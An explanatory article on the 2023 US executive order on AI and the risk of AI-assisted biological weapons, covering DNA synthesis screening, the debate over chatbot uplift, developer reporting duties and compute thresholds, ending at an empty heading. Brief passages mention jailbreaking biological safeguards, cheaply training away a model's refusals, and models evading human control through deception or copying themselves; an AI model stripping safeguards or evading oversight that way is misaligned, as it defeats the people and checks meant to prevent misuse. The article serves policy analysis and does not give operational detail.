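# The 2023 US Executive Order on AI and the Risk of AI-Assisted Biological Weapons

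## Background: engineered biology, DNA made to order and two kinds of AI

Executive Order 14110 was a directive on artificial intelligence (AI) that US President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. It covered subjects from fraud and discrimination to jobs and competition, but it treated the danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon as especially grave. The order placed duties on the companies that build the largest AI models and directed federal agencies to study and test the danger. It also used government research money to press firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Much of the debate since then has been about which part of making a biological weapon becomes easier with AI, and following that debate requires a little biology.

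### Engineering living things

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, which biologists write as four letters. Cells use stretches of it as instructions for making proteins, which carry out most of a cell's functions. Because a DNA sequence can be written as text, a researcher can store, email or edit it on a laptop.

Synthetic biology is the branch of biotechnology that tries to make redesigning organisms more like engineering. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied the field's security implications in 2018 and acknowledged that it had no universally agreed definition. Its distinguishing features are standard parts with known functions, software models, and prototypes that researchers build and then revise. Nearly all of this work has ordinary aims, such as treating disease, cleaning up pollution or raising crop yields.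 It is also dual-use, meaning it can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, an experiment on what makes a pathogen harder to fight may also lead to a treatment. Biosecurity is the effort to prevent the deliberate misuse of biological agents, knowledge and equipment, while biosafety deals with accidents.

Work in synthetic biology repeats four steps: design, build, test and learn. A team that wants an enzyme to break down a plastic, for example, first designs candidate proteins on a computer. To build them, the team obtains DNA that encodes each candidate and puts it into cells that will produce the protein. The team then tests whether the proteins break down the plastic, and uses what it learns to improve the next designs. This usually takes several rounds because living systems vary and often do not behave as predicted.

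Biden's order called for a study of how AI changes this loop, which the National Academies published as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The study committee found the largest gains in the design step and in the thinking that comes before it. In drug discovery, for instance, AI tools can generate thousands of candidate molecules in days, work that would probably have taken researchers years. The committee saw much less change in the build step, where a digital design becomes a physical thing, because AI tools do not necessarily remove the obstacles to producing what they design.

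Automation could change that. Some facilities, known as foundries, already use robots for building and testing, but in 2025 the National Academies still described them as costly, specialised and heavily dependent on human staff, and said fully "self-driving" laboratories were still in the future. By November 2026 the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, was describing laboratories in which AI runs experiments with little or no human participation (*Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, 2026). The two accounts probably differ less than they seem to, because the National Academies meant a facility that could carry a project through the whole loop, which is much more than running experiments unattended. The Congressional Research Service also repeated the older point that somebody has to synthesize and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works.

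### Buying DNA, printing DNA and screening orders

Laboratories commonly buy the DNA they need. A customer sends a sequence to a supplier, which assembles the molecule chemically or with enzymes and ships it. Products range from short single strands to whole genes and longer pieces. Policy documents call these products "synthetic nucleic acids", a term that also covers RNA, a molecule chemically similar to DNA. In *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, describes the technology as fundamental to American biotechnology and open to deliberate misuse.

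A laboratory can also buy a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA or RNA on the premises. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) that these machines fall outside controls on commercial suppliers. Once a customer owns one, no outside company sees each sequence unless the manufacturer has built a check into the machine.

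Suppliers matter to security because they can check orders for synthetic nucleic acids, and the customers who place them, before supplying anything. This is called synthesis screening. A deepfake or false news story made with AI can do harm without leaving the digital world, but the National Academies observed that a biological threat becomes real only when someone produces the agent. Anyone who relies on a synthesis company for the nucleic acids must first place an order.

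Suppliers screen both orders and customers. Software first compares the order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. A match alone doesn't establish bad intent, since a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to want a gene from a dangerous virus. So the supplier also checks who the customer is and whether the order fits their work, and it can refuse the sale or report it. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), sets out the department's guidance, which recommends that suppliers verify the legitimacy of everyone who receives a sequence of concern and that all parties keep records of the transfer. It also recommends that makers of benchtop machines verify their customers and identify sequences of concern before the machine makes them. Suppliers were doing some of this voluntarily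 from the mid-2000s, after the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 had shown that the technology could be used to make a pathogen.

### Chatbots and biological design tools

Worries about "AI and bioweapons" may concern either of two quite different kinds of AI. One is the large language model, or chatbot, which is trained mainly on text and can answer questions and give advice. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in 2022, is a familiar example. Users need no special training to ask it a question, and they get back an explanation, a plan or a suggestion about why something went wrong.

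A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data that predicts or designs molecules such as proteins or DNA. AlphaFold, the best-known related model, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Google DeepMind trained it on about 200,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined by experiment, and its 2021 release met a 50-year-old challenge. Other tools work in the opposite direction. The user specifies a shape or function, and the model proposes a sequence that might produce it. The output is a string of letters or a set of coordinates, which is of little use to someone who cannot judge it and make the molecule.

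Evidence about one kind of AI does not necessarily apply to the other. The National Academies committee studied only tools trained on biological data and excluded general chatbots. Its reassuring findings about what AI could design in 2025 therefore do not settle whether a chatbot could coach a beginner through work that experts already know how to do. A trial of beginners using chatbots also does not show what a trained virologist might do with a design tool.

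The two kinds of AI have begun to overlap. CRISPR-GPT, from 2024, is a language model that designs gene-editing experiments. A general chatbot can also operate specialist design software for a user who asks for a molecule in plain English.

Some vocabulary applies to both technologies. An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For language models, engineers commonly estimate it as

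C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. One widely used result, which the National Academies cite, puts the most efficient ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters would then train on 2 trillion tokens, and C comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The figure appeals to regulators because a developer can work it out before the model exists. It is a measure of effort, though, and only a rough guide to ability: a small model trained on the right biological data can beat a far larger chatbot at a narrow task. Biden's order nonetheless used size as part of its test for a "dual-use foundation model", its legal term for a large, general AI model that performs well, or could easily be made to, at tasks posing serious security risks.

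Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse, block an account or add a safeguard later. Developers of open-weight models can't do this for copies that people have already downloaded.

Developers test AI systems by red-teaming, which means deliberately looking for harmful behaviour or failures. OpenAI has opened part of this work to outsiders. According to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI's latest competition offers up to $50,000 to people who can defeat ChatGPT's biological safeguards with a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past all of them.

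Red-teaming can show that a model will give a dangerous answer. Whether the answer matters depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources, usually the internet alone. For example, if 10 of 100 beginners completed a laboratory task with a search engine and 15 of 100 did so with a chatbot, the uplift would be five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. The factor sounds much more alarming, though both figures describe the same result. Measured uplift also depends heavily on the task. A written test misses tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly.

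### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written directive from the president. Neither the Constitution nor any statute grants a general power to issue one, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, but lawyers accept the power as inherent in the office. An order has the force of law only if it rests on power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2014).

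A president can tell federal agencies what to study, what to publish and how to use the discretion they already have. Agencies can attach conditions to research grants. An executive order can also invoke existing statutes that let the government demand things of private companies, and Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from AI developers. He could not create a licensing system for AI by executive order, make new crimes, or spend money that Congress had not appropriated.

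Congress, the courts or a later president can undo an executive order, and presidents do so routinely. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes how new presidents reversed policy on the union rights notices that federal contractors must post in 1993, 2001 and 2009, each within weeks of taking office.

### The law already in place

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, commits its member states never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The ban depends on purpose, which suits a dual-use field where the same culture of bacteria may be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons programme. This also makes violations hard to prove, and the negotiators created no inspectorate to check compliance.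 The treaty requires each member to outlaw such weapons at home, and Congress did so in 1990 with a statute that makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon.

That statute punishes people with hostile intent, while the Federal Select Agent Program restricts access to especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the program and keep the list of agents it covers. A laboratory that wants to hold, use or transfer anything on the list must register and accept inspections, and the people who handle the material must pass a federal security check.

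According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity, and the only enforceable penalties for breaches are those of the Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents. The remaining rules are a mixture of narrower laws, guidance and self-governance that varies with the experiment and the organism. Congress has not passed a law giving any agency broad authority over AI either, so when Biden issued his order, an official who feared that a chatbot might help someone poison people had no regulator to call.

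### Timeline, 2023 to November 2026

- 30 October 2023: Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), citing his authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States".
- 29 April 2024: The White House science office published the screening rules that the order had called for, in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). They applied to buyers with federal life-sciences funding.
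- 24 October 2024: Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. It told the US AI Safety Institute, a new office within NIST, to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models, including tests of whether they could speed up bioweapons development.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office.
- 5 May 2025: Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. It required agencies to revise or replace the screening rules, as a notice on ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records.
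- June 2026: The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. One of the organisers, the Foundation for American Innovation, announced it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).
- June 2026: Trump signed a new order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), with provisions on software vulnerabilities and on the secure deployment of the most capable models.
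- July 2026: The White House issued a policy on high-risk life-sciences research. The director of the National Institutes of Health described its first principle as a judgement that some research is too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).
- 5 November 2026: The White House replaced the 2024 screening rules. Under the old ones suppliers largely vouched for themselves; under the new ones NIST will verify the screening, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* sets out. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative stresses, still binds only those who take federal research money.

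## The case that AI lowers the barriers to biological weapons, and the first objections

The worry behind the order's biological provisions took shape in public during the year or so before Biden signed it. Its proponents seldom set it out as a formal argument, but it rests on four premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm and would use a biological agent to do it.
2. They fail, or never try, because they lack knowledge, practical skill, materials or the ability to design an agent.
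3. AI supplies some of what they lack.
4. Other safeguards, such as DNA screening and police work, do not make up the difference.

If all four hold, AI makes a biological attack more likely, or makes a successful one worse.

The premise about motive assumes that some people would choose a biological weapon over something simpler. According to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, people who want to do harm usually pick the tool most likely to work, which for almost any purpose is a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. A virus cannot be aimed at a chosen target. Even Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, one of the fullest statements of the case for concern, accepts that very few people have the motive. A very small number may be enough if the agent is contagious, but then the size of the risk depends on whether AI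 helps those particular people.

The premise that missing knowledge and skill hold people back can also fail. If the real obstacle is getting materials, or keeping a group together in secret for years, better advice changes little. The argument also requires AI to add something to what people can already do. A chatbot that explains virology correctly adds nothing for a reader who would have found the same explanation in a textbook, or who cannot act on it. Proponents could fairly easily show a gap in the remaining safeguards, because American DNA suppliers screened orders only voluntarily in 2023.

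The risk depends heavily on how many steps of an attack AI makes easier. In an invented example, an attack takes five independent steps, and a beginner has a one-in-ten chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A chatbot that raises the chance on one step to one in two makes success five times likelier, or 1 in 20,000. If it does the same for all five steps, the chance becomes 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32. Critics who looked at the chatbots of 2023 saw at most the smaller change. Proponents mostly worried that later models would make the other four steps easier too.

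### Who made the case

Sandbrink, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, first posted his paper in June 2023. He began with a 2022 demonstration in which Urbina and colleagues had a drug-discovery system propose new toxic chemicals, and he argued that biological agents could be worse because some of them spread. His main contribution was to distinguish chatbots from biological design tools, a term he introduced. Without either technology, most people cannot obtain dangerous agents and only a few could cause harm on a large scale. Chatbots might give more people the abilities that experts already have. Design tools might let experts make agents that are worse than those found in nature, or predictable enough to interest a state. With both technologies, more people might be able to obtain these worse agents.

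He expected chatbots to help by teaching, by planning and by coaching people through laboratory work. He thought they might later direct laboratory robots, letting a small group do the work of a large one. He also argued that if AI merely makes the work look easier, more people will try it and one of them may succeed. Still, he called the risks "largely speculative" and asked for studies comparing AI with the internet.

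That same month, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of students without scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots offered help with several stages of the problem. Soice and colleagues concluded that such models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified".

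An hour of questions is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion, especially since no laboratory work tested whether anyone could use the answers. The chatbots also left out key steps, Science|Business reported. Two US senators nonetheless cited the exercise when they asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to investigate the risk. The MIT researchers wanted outside tests of models before release, removal of harmful material from training data, and screening of all synthetic DNA, according to MIT News.

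In July, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee about six months of work with biosecurity experts. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, said that some steps towards biological harm require specialised knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. He said the models of the day could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

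His forecast relied on three trends. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of algorithms was doubling every year. Multiplied together, these give roughly six- to twentyfold growth a year. But they measure what goes into a model, and the testimony gives no way to convert them into a chance of success in the laboratory. Amodei described the biological findings only in outline and offered senators private briefings. He said officials and researchers who had already been briefed found the results "disquieting", but the public had no way to check. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* describes the reaction to the hearing. Amodei asked Congress to require safety tests before release, starting with biology and other national security risks,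 and to fund work on the science of testing.

Four days before the hearing, his company and six others had made weaker commitments. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the others as Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts red-team new models. Testing was to include how a model might "lower barriers to entry" for biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The companies also agreed to publish their safety evaluations as far as they responsibly could. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any yet released, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, and they stated no penalty for breaking them. The White House's announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial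 Intelligence Companies*, added that the administration was already developing an executive order.

### The missing comparison with the internet

None of these sources published a measurement of uplift. Soice and colleagues had no comparison group of students using a search engine, as Sandbrink pointed out in his paper. Without one, the exercise cannot show whether the chatbot taught the students something hard to find or just saved them a few searches.

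Days after Biden signed the order, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made this gap the centre of a long attack on the literature, *Propaganda or Science* (2023). 1a3orn followed up the citations on biological risk they could find in a single policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release with open weights. 1a3orn wanted evidence that a chatbot provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that lack of such information is what stops them from making biological weapons. 1a3orn observes that governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling refined uranium, without restricting physics textbooks.

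According to 1a3orn, no citation gave good evidence of either, and some were only background. The policy paper cited OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 as a sign of danger, but the compounds it described were already public. Anthropic had published a summary of more than 150 hours of expert testing, but not the data, and had not said whether the experts had spent as long using a search engine. Sandbrink's paper offered possibilities and labelled them as such. The remaining citation was the MIT exercise, which other policy papers were also citing.

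A follow-up exercise, apparently from the same group, used an open-weight model with its safeguards removed and again had no search-only comparison. The researchers replied that they had never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere, only that chatbots make it easier to find and understand, and that ease affects what people do. Their defence read just as well when 1a3orn replaced the chatbot with "Google search".

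According to comments on *Propaganda or Science* on the forum LessWrong, the policy paper had a footnote disclaiming any view that existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn admitted having paid too little attention to this distinction, but replied that the paper's claims concerned the indefinite future while its policies were to start soon. Another reader compared the issue to programming, where you could spend hours learning online how to build a web application, but asking ChatGPT is much easier. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a chatbot is harmless because the information is already public, though it doesn't show how much easier a chatbot makes biology.

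The argument about secrecy is harder to settle. An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the follow-up exercise, explained that researchers in the field often hold evidence they think too dangerous to share. The employee conceded that someone who misreads such evidence is still wrong, and that secrecy makes the mistake harder to catch. 1a3orn replied that an organisation seeking laws on the strength of secret information has to be beyond reproach in everything it does make public. This problem outlasted the order. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found growing evidence that general-purpose AI was lowering some barriers for both novices and experts, but key evidence about attackers' technical bottlenecks was still confidential.

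1a3orn also noted that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had supported many of the organisations in the citation trail, and suggested that it was paying for research that could be cited in support of a policy it already favoured. This part of the case is weaker because, as one commenter pointed out, Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where the researcher whose paper 1a3orn cited for the view that knowledge is *not* the main obstacle worked.

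### Tacit knowledge and earlier weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, thinks the main obstacle is knowledge, mostly of a kind that a chatbot cannot provide. She and a colleague interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet weapons programmes, from technicians to managers. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that officials and analysts have repeatedly said since the 1980s that expertise was no longer needed, including when DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR arrived.

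Her best example comes from the Soviet Union, where scientists at a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive written instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce it. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them, and they still had to adapt the process to the site.

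Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gave two more examples in *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. At Vector, a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s, accomplished virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. Veterans of the American programme, which had started from nothing, told her it took them about two decades. She also recalled asking a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said that of course they could and that it was easy, but after she asked him to go through it stage by stage, he changed his mind.

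In her view, beginners can't tell a chatbot's good advice from bad, so its mistakes go unnoticed. She also argues that even correct instructions leave out the adjustments a particular laboratory needs, and that turning a successful experiment into a weapon is difficult because each later stage requires different skills and a failure in one can ruin the rest. The steps in a real programme are therefore less independent than the five in the invented example.

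Secrecy makes these problems worse. Leaders of a hidden programme keep staff apart, which stops them learning from one another, and promote loyal people over more capable ones. In South Africa's programme, for example, a dentist at one point ran one of the facilities.

Sandbrink had anticipated part of the objection. He expected AI to do little for physical skills such as pipetting, but thought it could help with unwritten adjustments to a procedure. He thought it could also help with "communal" knowledge, which arises when people from several specialisms work together, because a chatbot can draw on many disciplines. For Ouagrham-Gormley, communal knowledge belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. The two probably mean different things by the term. A chatbot can plausibly tell a virologist what an engineer would say, but it's much harder to see how it could supply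 the habits of a group that has worked together for years.

Both sides of the argument cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. It had money, dedicated members and strong motivation, but it failed. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took this as a sign that biological weapons may be far harder to make than many people had alleged. The cult did make the nerve agent sarin, and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the cult, said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that it did better with chemical weapons because growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe.

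Sandbrink draws nearly the opposite lesson. The cult's chief biologist was a trained virologist who had the relevant instructions, but by one account he misunderstood something basic about his material, and he couldn't get a crucial experiment to work. An AI assistant might have helped with both problems. Ouagrham-Gormley answers that the biologist's knowledge did not apply to the agents the cult had chosen. Danzig's study also found, as Fox News reported at the time, that even seemingly marginal groups can succeed with persistence and luck.

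One failure from thirty years ago isn't enough evidence to settle this, and there are very few others. Most of Ouagrham-Gormley's detailed evidence comes from states that wanted dependable weapons, and a terrorist might accept less reliable ones. The history shows that instructions alone were often not enough, even for professionals, but not how they would have done with something that answered their questions at every step.

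### The RAND reply

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the tacit-knowledge objection. They argue that safety assessments wrongly treat tacit knowledge as a requirement and so create a false sense of security. One of their main examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no formal expertise but carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb in 2011. They use this case and past efforts to document work on viruses to list "elements of success" in technical projects, all of which a chatbot can put into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding virology task and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

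The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can master difficult practical work. But the work was chemistry, and Danzig's contrast between chemistry and biology is a reason not to extend the example to biological weapons. The bomber also succeeded without a chatbot, since no useful one existed in 2011. His success is evidence that the barrier was already lower than people thought, which is a problem for the wider argument because it leaves less for AI to lower.

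The conversations with chatbots have a different weakness. Brent and McKelvey assessed the answers themselves, whereas a beginner would have had to recognise any errors and then do the work. Ouagrham-Gormley criticises analysts who reduce tacit knowledge to written tips, and their list of elements that words can convey seems open to that criticism. The RAND paper is still a useful challenge to the other side, because anyone who relies on tacit knowledge should be able to say which stage needs it and why explanation isn't enough. Experiments can then test those claims, and researchers have since given beginners laboratory tasks with and without AI.

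Brent and McKelvey have a stronger complaint, that existing benchmarks overlook the help AI gives to people who already have skills. Oliver Crook, an Oxford researcher who builds biological design tools, made a similar point to Science|Business in 2023. He worried less about high school students than about scientists with doctorates who gained access to unfamiliar fields. Such scientists can judge advice and already know how to work in a laboratory, so the tacit-knowledge objection is much weaker for them. Ouagrham-Gormley herself told Hear This Idea that a trained biologist would have less to learn than a beginner, though it might still take years.

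### Materials and the remaining safeguards

Other critics argue that the main obstacle is getting materials and equipment. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge, replies that laboratory automation and outsourcing may shrink this obstacle, and that some kinds of knowledge help people overcome it. This is reasonable, but it is a forecast about laboratories and suppliers, and a high score on a written test can't confirm it.

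The companies' own answer was to build safeguards into their models. Amodei told the Senate that Anthropic had trained its model to be less likely to answer harmful requests and had built systems to catch users who tried. He also warned that malicious people might steal a model, build one themselves or adapt an open-weight one. Kevin Esvelt, one of the researchers behind the MIT exercise, told Science|Business that people would strip any safeguard from an open-weight model within days of its release.

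Sandbrink therefore put much of his hope in compulsory screening of DNA orders. Ouagrham-Gormley instead favours export controls, which force a covert programme to piece together equipment that may not be compatible, and on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. She argues that even the prospect of an inspection has led programmes to stop work, move their equipment or destroy stocks. She also wants the National Academies or the National Institutes of Health to observe what working scientists can do with AI before anyone regulates it.

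## What the order asked of AI developers

In 2023 the companies behind the leading chatbots held much of the evidence about how much their products could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic had offered senators private briefings, and the voluntary commitments of July let each company decide how much of its testing it could responsibly publish. Section 4.2 of Biden's order let the government demand some of this information. Companies had to report on their largest models, but they did not need a licence to build one or approval to release it.

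### Which models the definition covered

The duty fell on companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or had shown that they intended to. Under section 3(k) of the order, as the White House issued it, a dual-use foundation model is one that

- learned from broad data;
- generally uses self-supervision, which means learning by predicting parts of the data itself, without labels that people have written;
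- has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- works across a wide range of contexts; and
- performs very well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

The first example of such a task is making it much easier for "non-experts" to design, produce, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The others are carrying out powerful automated cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called all three dangers "somewhat speculative" but saw early signs of the relevant abilities in the best models at the time. His comments appear in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a set of expert notes published three days after Biden signed the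 order.

The word "non-experts" reflects the worry about beginners that the MIT classroom exercise had made prominent. A model that mainly helped trained virologists could still qualify, because the listed tasks are only examples.

A model met the definition even if its developer released it with safeguards, such as training a chatbot to decline questions about pathogens. As Scharre explains in a note for CNAS, these safeguards can be removed. A company may spend tens of millions of dollars training a model, and someone else can then train away its refusals for a few hundred dollars.

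### What companies had to report

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies. Companies had to describe their current and planned training of these models, including the physical and digital security around it. They had to say who owned and held the model weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests and explain what they had done in response.

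NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming that these reports would follow. Until it did, companies had to include any red-teaming results they already had on a short list of dangers. The first was whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The others were software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and models that copy themselves. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are in the definition but not on this list.

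The interim wording covered only tests that "the company has conducted". Section 4.2 did not require companies to test their models for biological risks, so a company that had never done so had no results to send. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, expected the reporting duty to push companies into testing anyway, because they would not want to look irresponsible to the regulator. That seems right for the well-known chatbot companies, which had already publicly promised such tests, but it is less convincing for a small developer of biological models little known outside the field.

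Scharre pointed out that the order also did not say what the government would do if it judged a company's safety measures inadequate. Officials who read an alarming report could warn the company or ask Congress for a law, but section 4.2 gave them no power to delay a release. The European Union's AI Act goes further. Heim and Koessler explain that it requires developers of general-purpose models above its compute threshold to evaluate them and reduce any serious risks to society.

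Companies that reported how they guarded their model weights could still publish them. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, later found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models.

Section 4.2 also required anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. It directed Commerce to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. The cloud provisions were about cyberattacks, and Biden based them on emergency economic powers.

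### Two compute thresholds

Nobody knows before training whether a model will be good at helping people make weapons, so Section 4.2(b) used training compute to decide who had to report. The Commerce Department was supposed to set the technical conditions and update them regularly. Until it set them, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to any model trained on "primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10²³ operations.

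The general threshold was high: a model that reached it would have about 900 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens of training data, at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. According to Scharre, officials said they chose the figure to cover future systems but not existing ones. GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to leaked information. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no developer that had officially reported a model above the threshold. They estimated that the computing for a 10²⁶-operation training run would cost roughly $70 million, under optimistic assumptions about chip rental prices.

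The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so at the same prices a training run that reaches it costs about $70,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford. Tim Fist, also of CNAS, calculated that the smallest cluster the order covered could train a model to 10²⁶ operations in about 40 days and to 10²³ in just under an hour.

Fist thought the lower threshold made "a lot of sense" because narrow biological models were a fairly clear way for someone to do a lot of harm soon. He cited the 2022 demonstration in which a drug-discovery system proposed toxic chemicals. But the biological threshold would not have applied to such a system, because it works with small molecules, not biological sequences.

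The lower threshold also fits badly with the definition in section 3(k). A model trained only on protein sequences was not trained on broad data in any ordinary sense, and it may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. Section 4.2(b) nonetheless directed the Secretary to require reports for "any model" above the biological threshold. Fist and the research organisation Epoch AI both took this to add narrow models to the general ones. Epoch AI had collected data on nearly a hundred biological models for its *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*.

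### Three biological models above the threshold

Evo 2, a model that predicts and designs DNA, makes a good worked example because both of the numbers that the usual formula needs are public. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, built it with the chipmaker NVIDIA and several universities. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the training data came to 9.3 trillion nucleotides, each of which counts as one token. Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* gives the model's size as 40 billion parameters. The estimate is then

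C ≈ 6 × N × D = 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

The Center for Health Security estimates that training Evo 2 took 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, which is very close to the rough formula's result. That is about 22 times the biological threshold and about 2% of the general one.

The Evo 2 preprint is dated 19 February 2025, thirty days after Trump revoked the order. But training had taken several months on more than 2,000 chips, so at least part of it happened while the order still applied, and the order covered ongoing training as well as finished models. It is less clear whether the order covered Evo 2's developer, the Arc Institute, because it referred to "companies" and the institute is a nonprofit, although its partner NVIDIA is a company.

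ESM3, a model that designs proteins, is a simpler case. The order had been in force for almost eight months when the start-up EvolutionaryScale launched the model on 25 June 2024, a date given in Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale Launches with ESM3* (2024). Biohub's *ESM3* reports that the largest version has 98 billion parameters and was trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, which is ten times the biological threshold.

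EvolutionaryScale lists 771 billion tokens of training data, so the formula gives 6 × 98 billion × 771 billion, or about 4.5 × 10²³, which is lower than the figure above. The 771 billion are unique tokens, while the formula counts every token the model processes, including repeats. A little more than two passes through the data would explain the gap. Both figures are well above the threshold, so ESM3 met the order's interim test. Federal law would have kept any report on it confidential.

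The first model known to have passed the threshold was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model from Tsinghua University and the company BioMap Research. Epoch AI estimated that training it took about 6 × 10²³ operations. The training ended on 30 June 2023, four months before Biden signed the order, and an American reporting rule would probably not have applied to its developers anyway. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Epoch AI found that the compute used for biological models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so a developer at a tenth of the threshold could expect to pass it with a new model about a year later.

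### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

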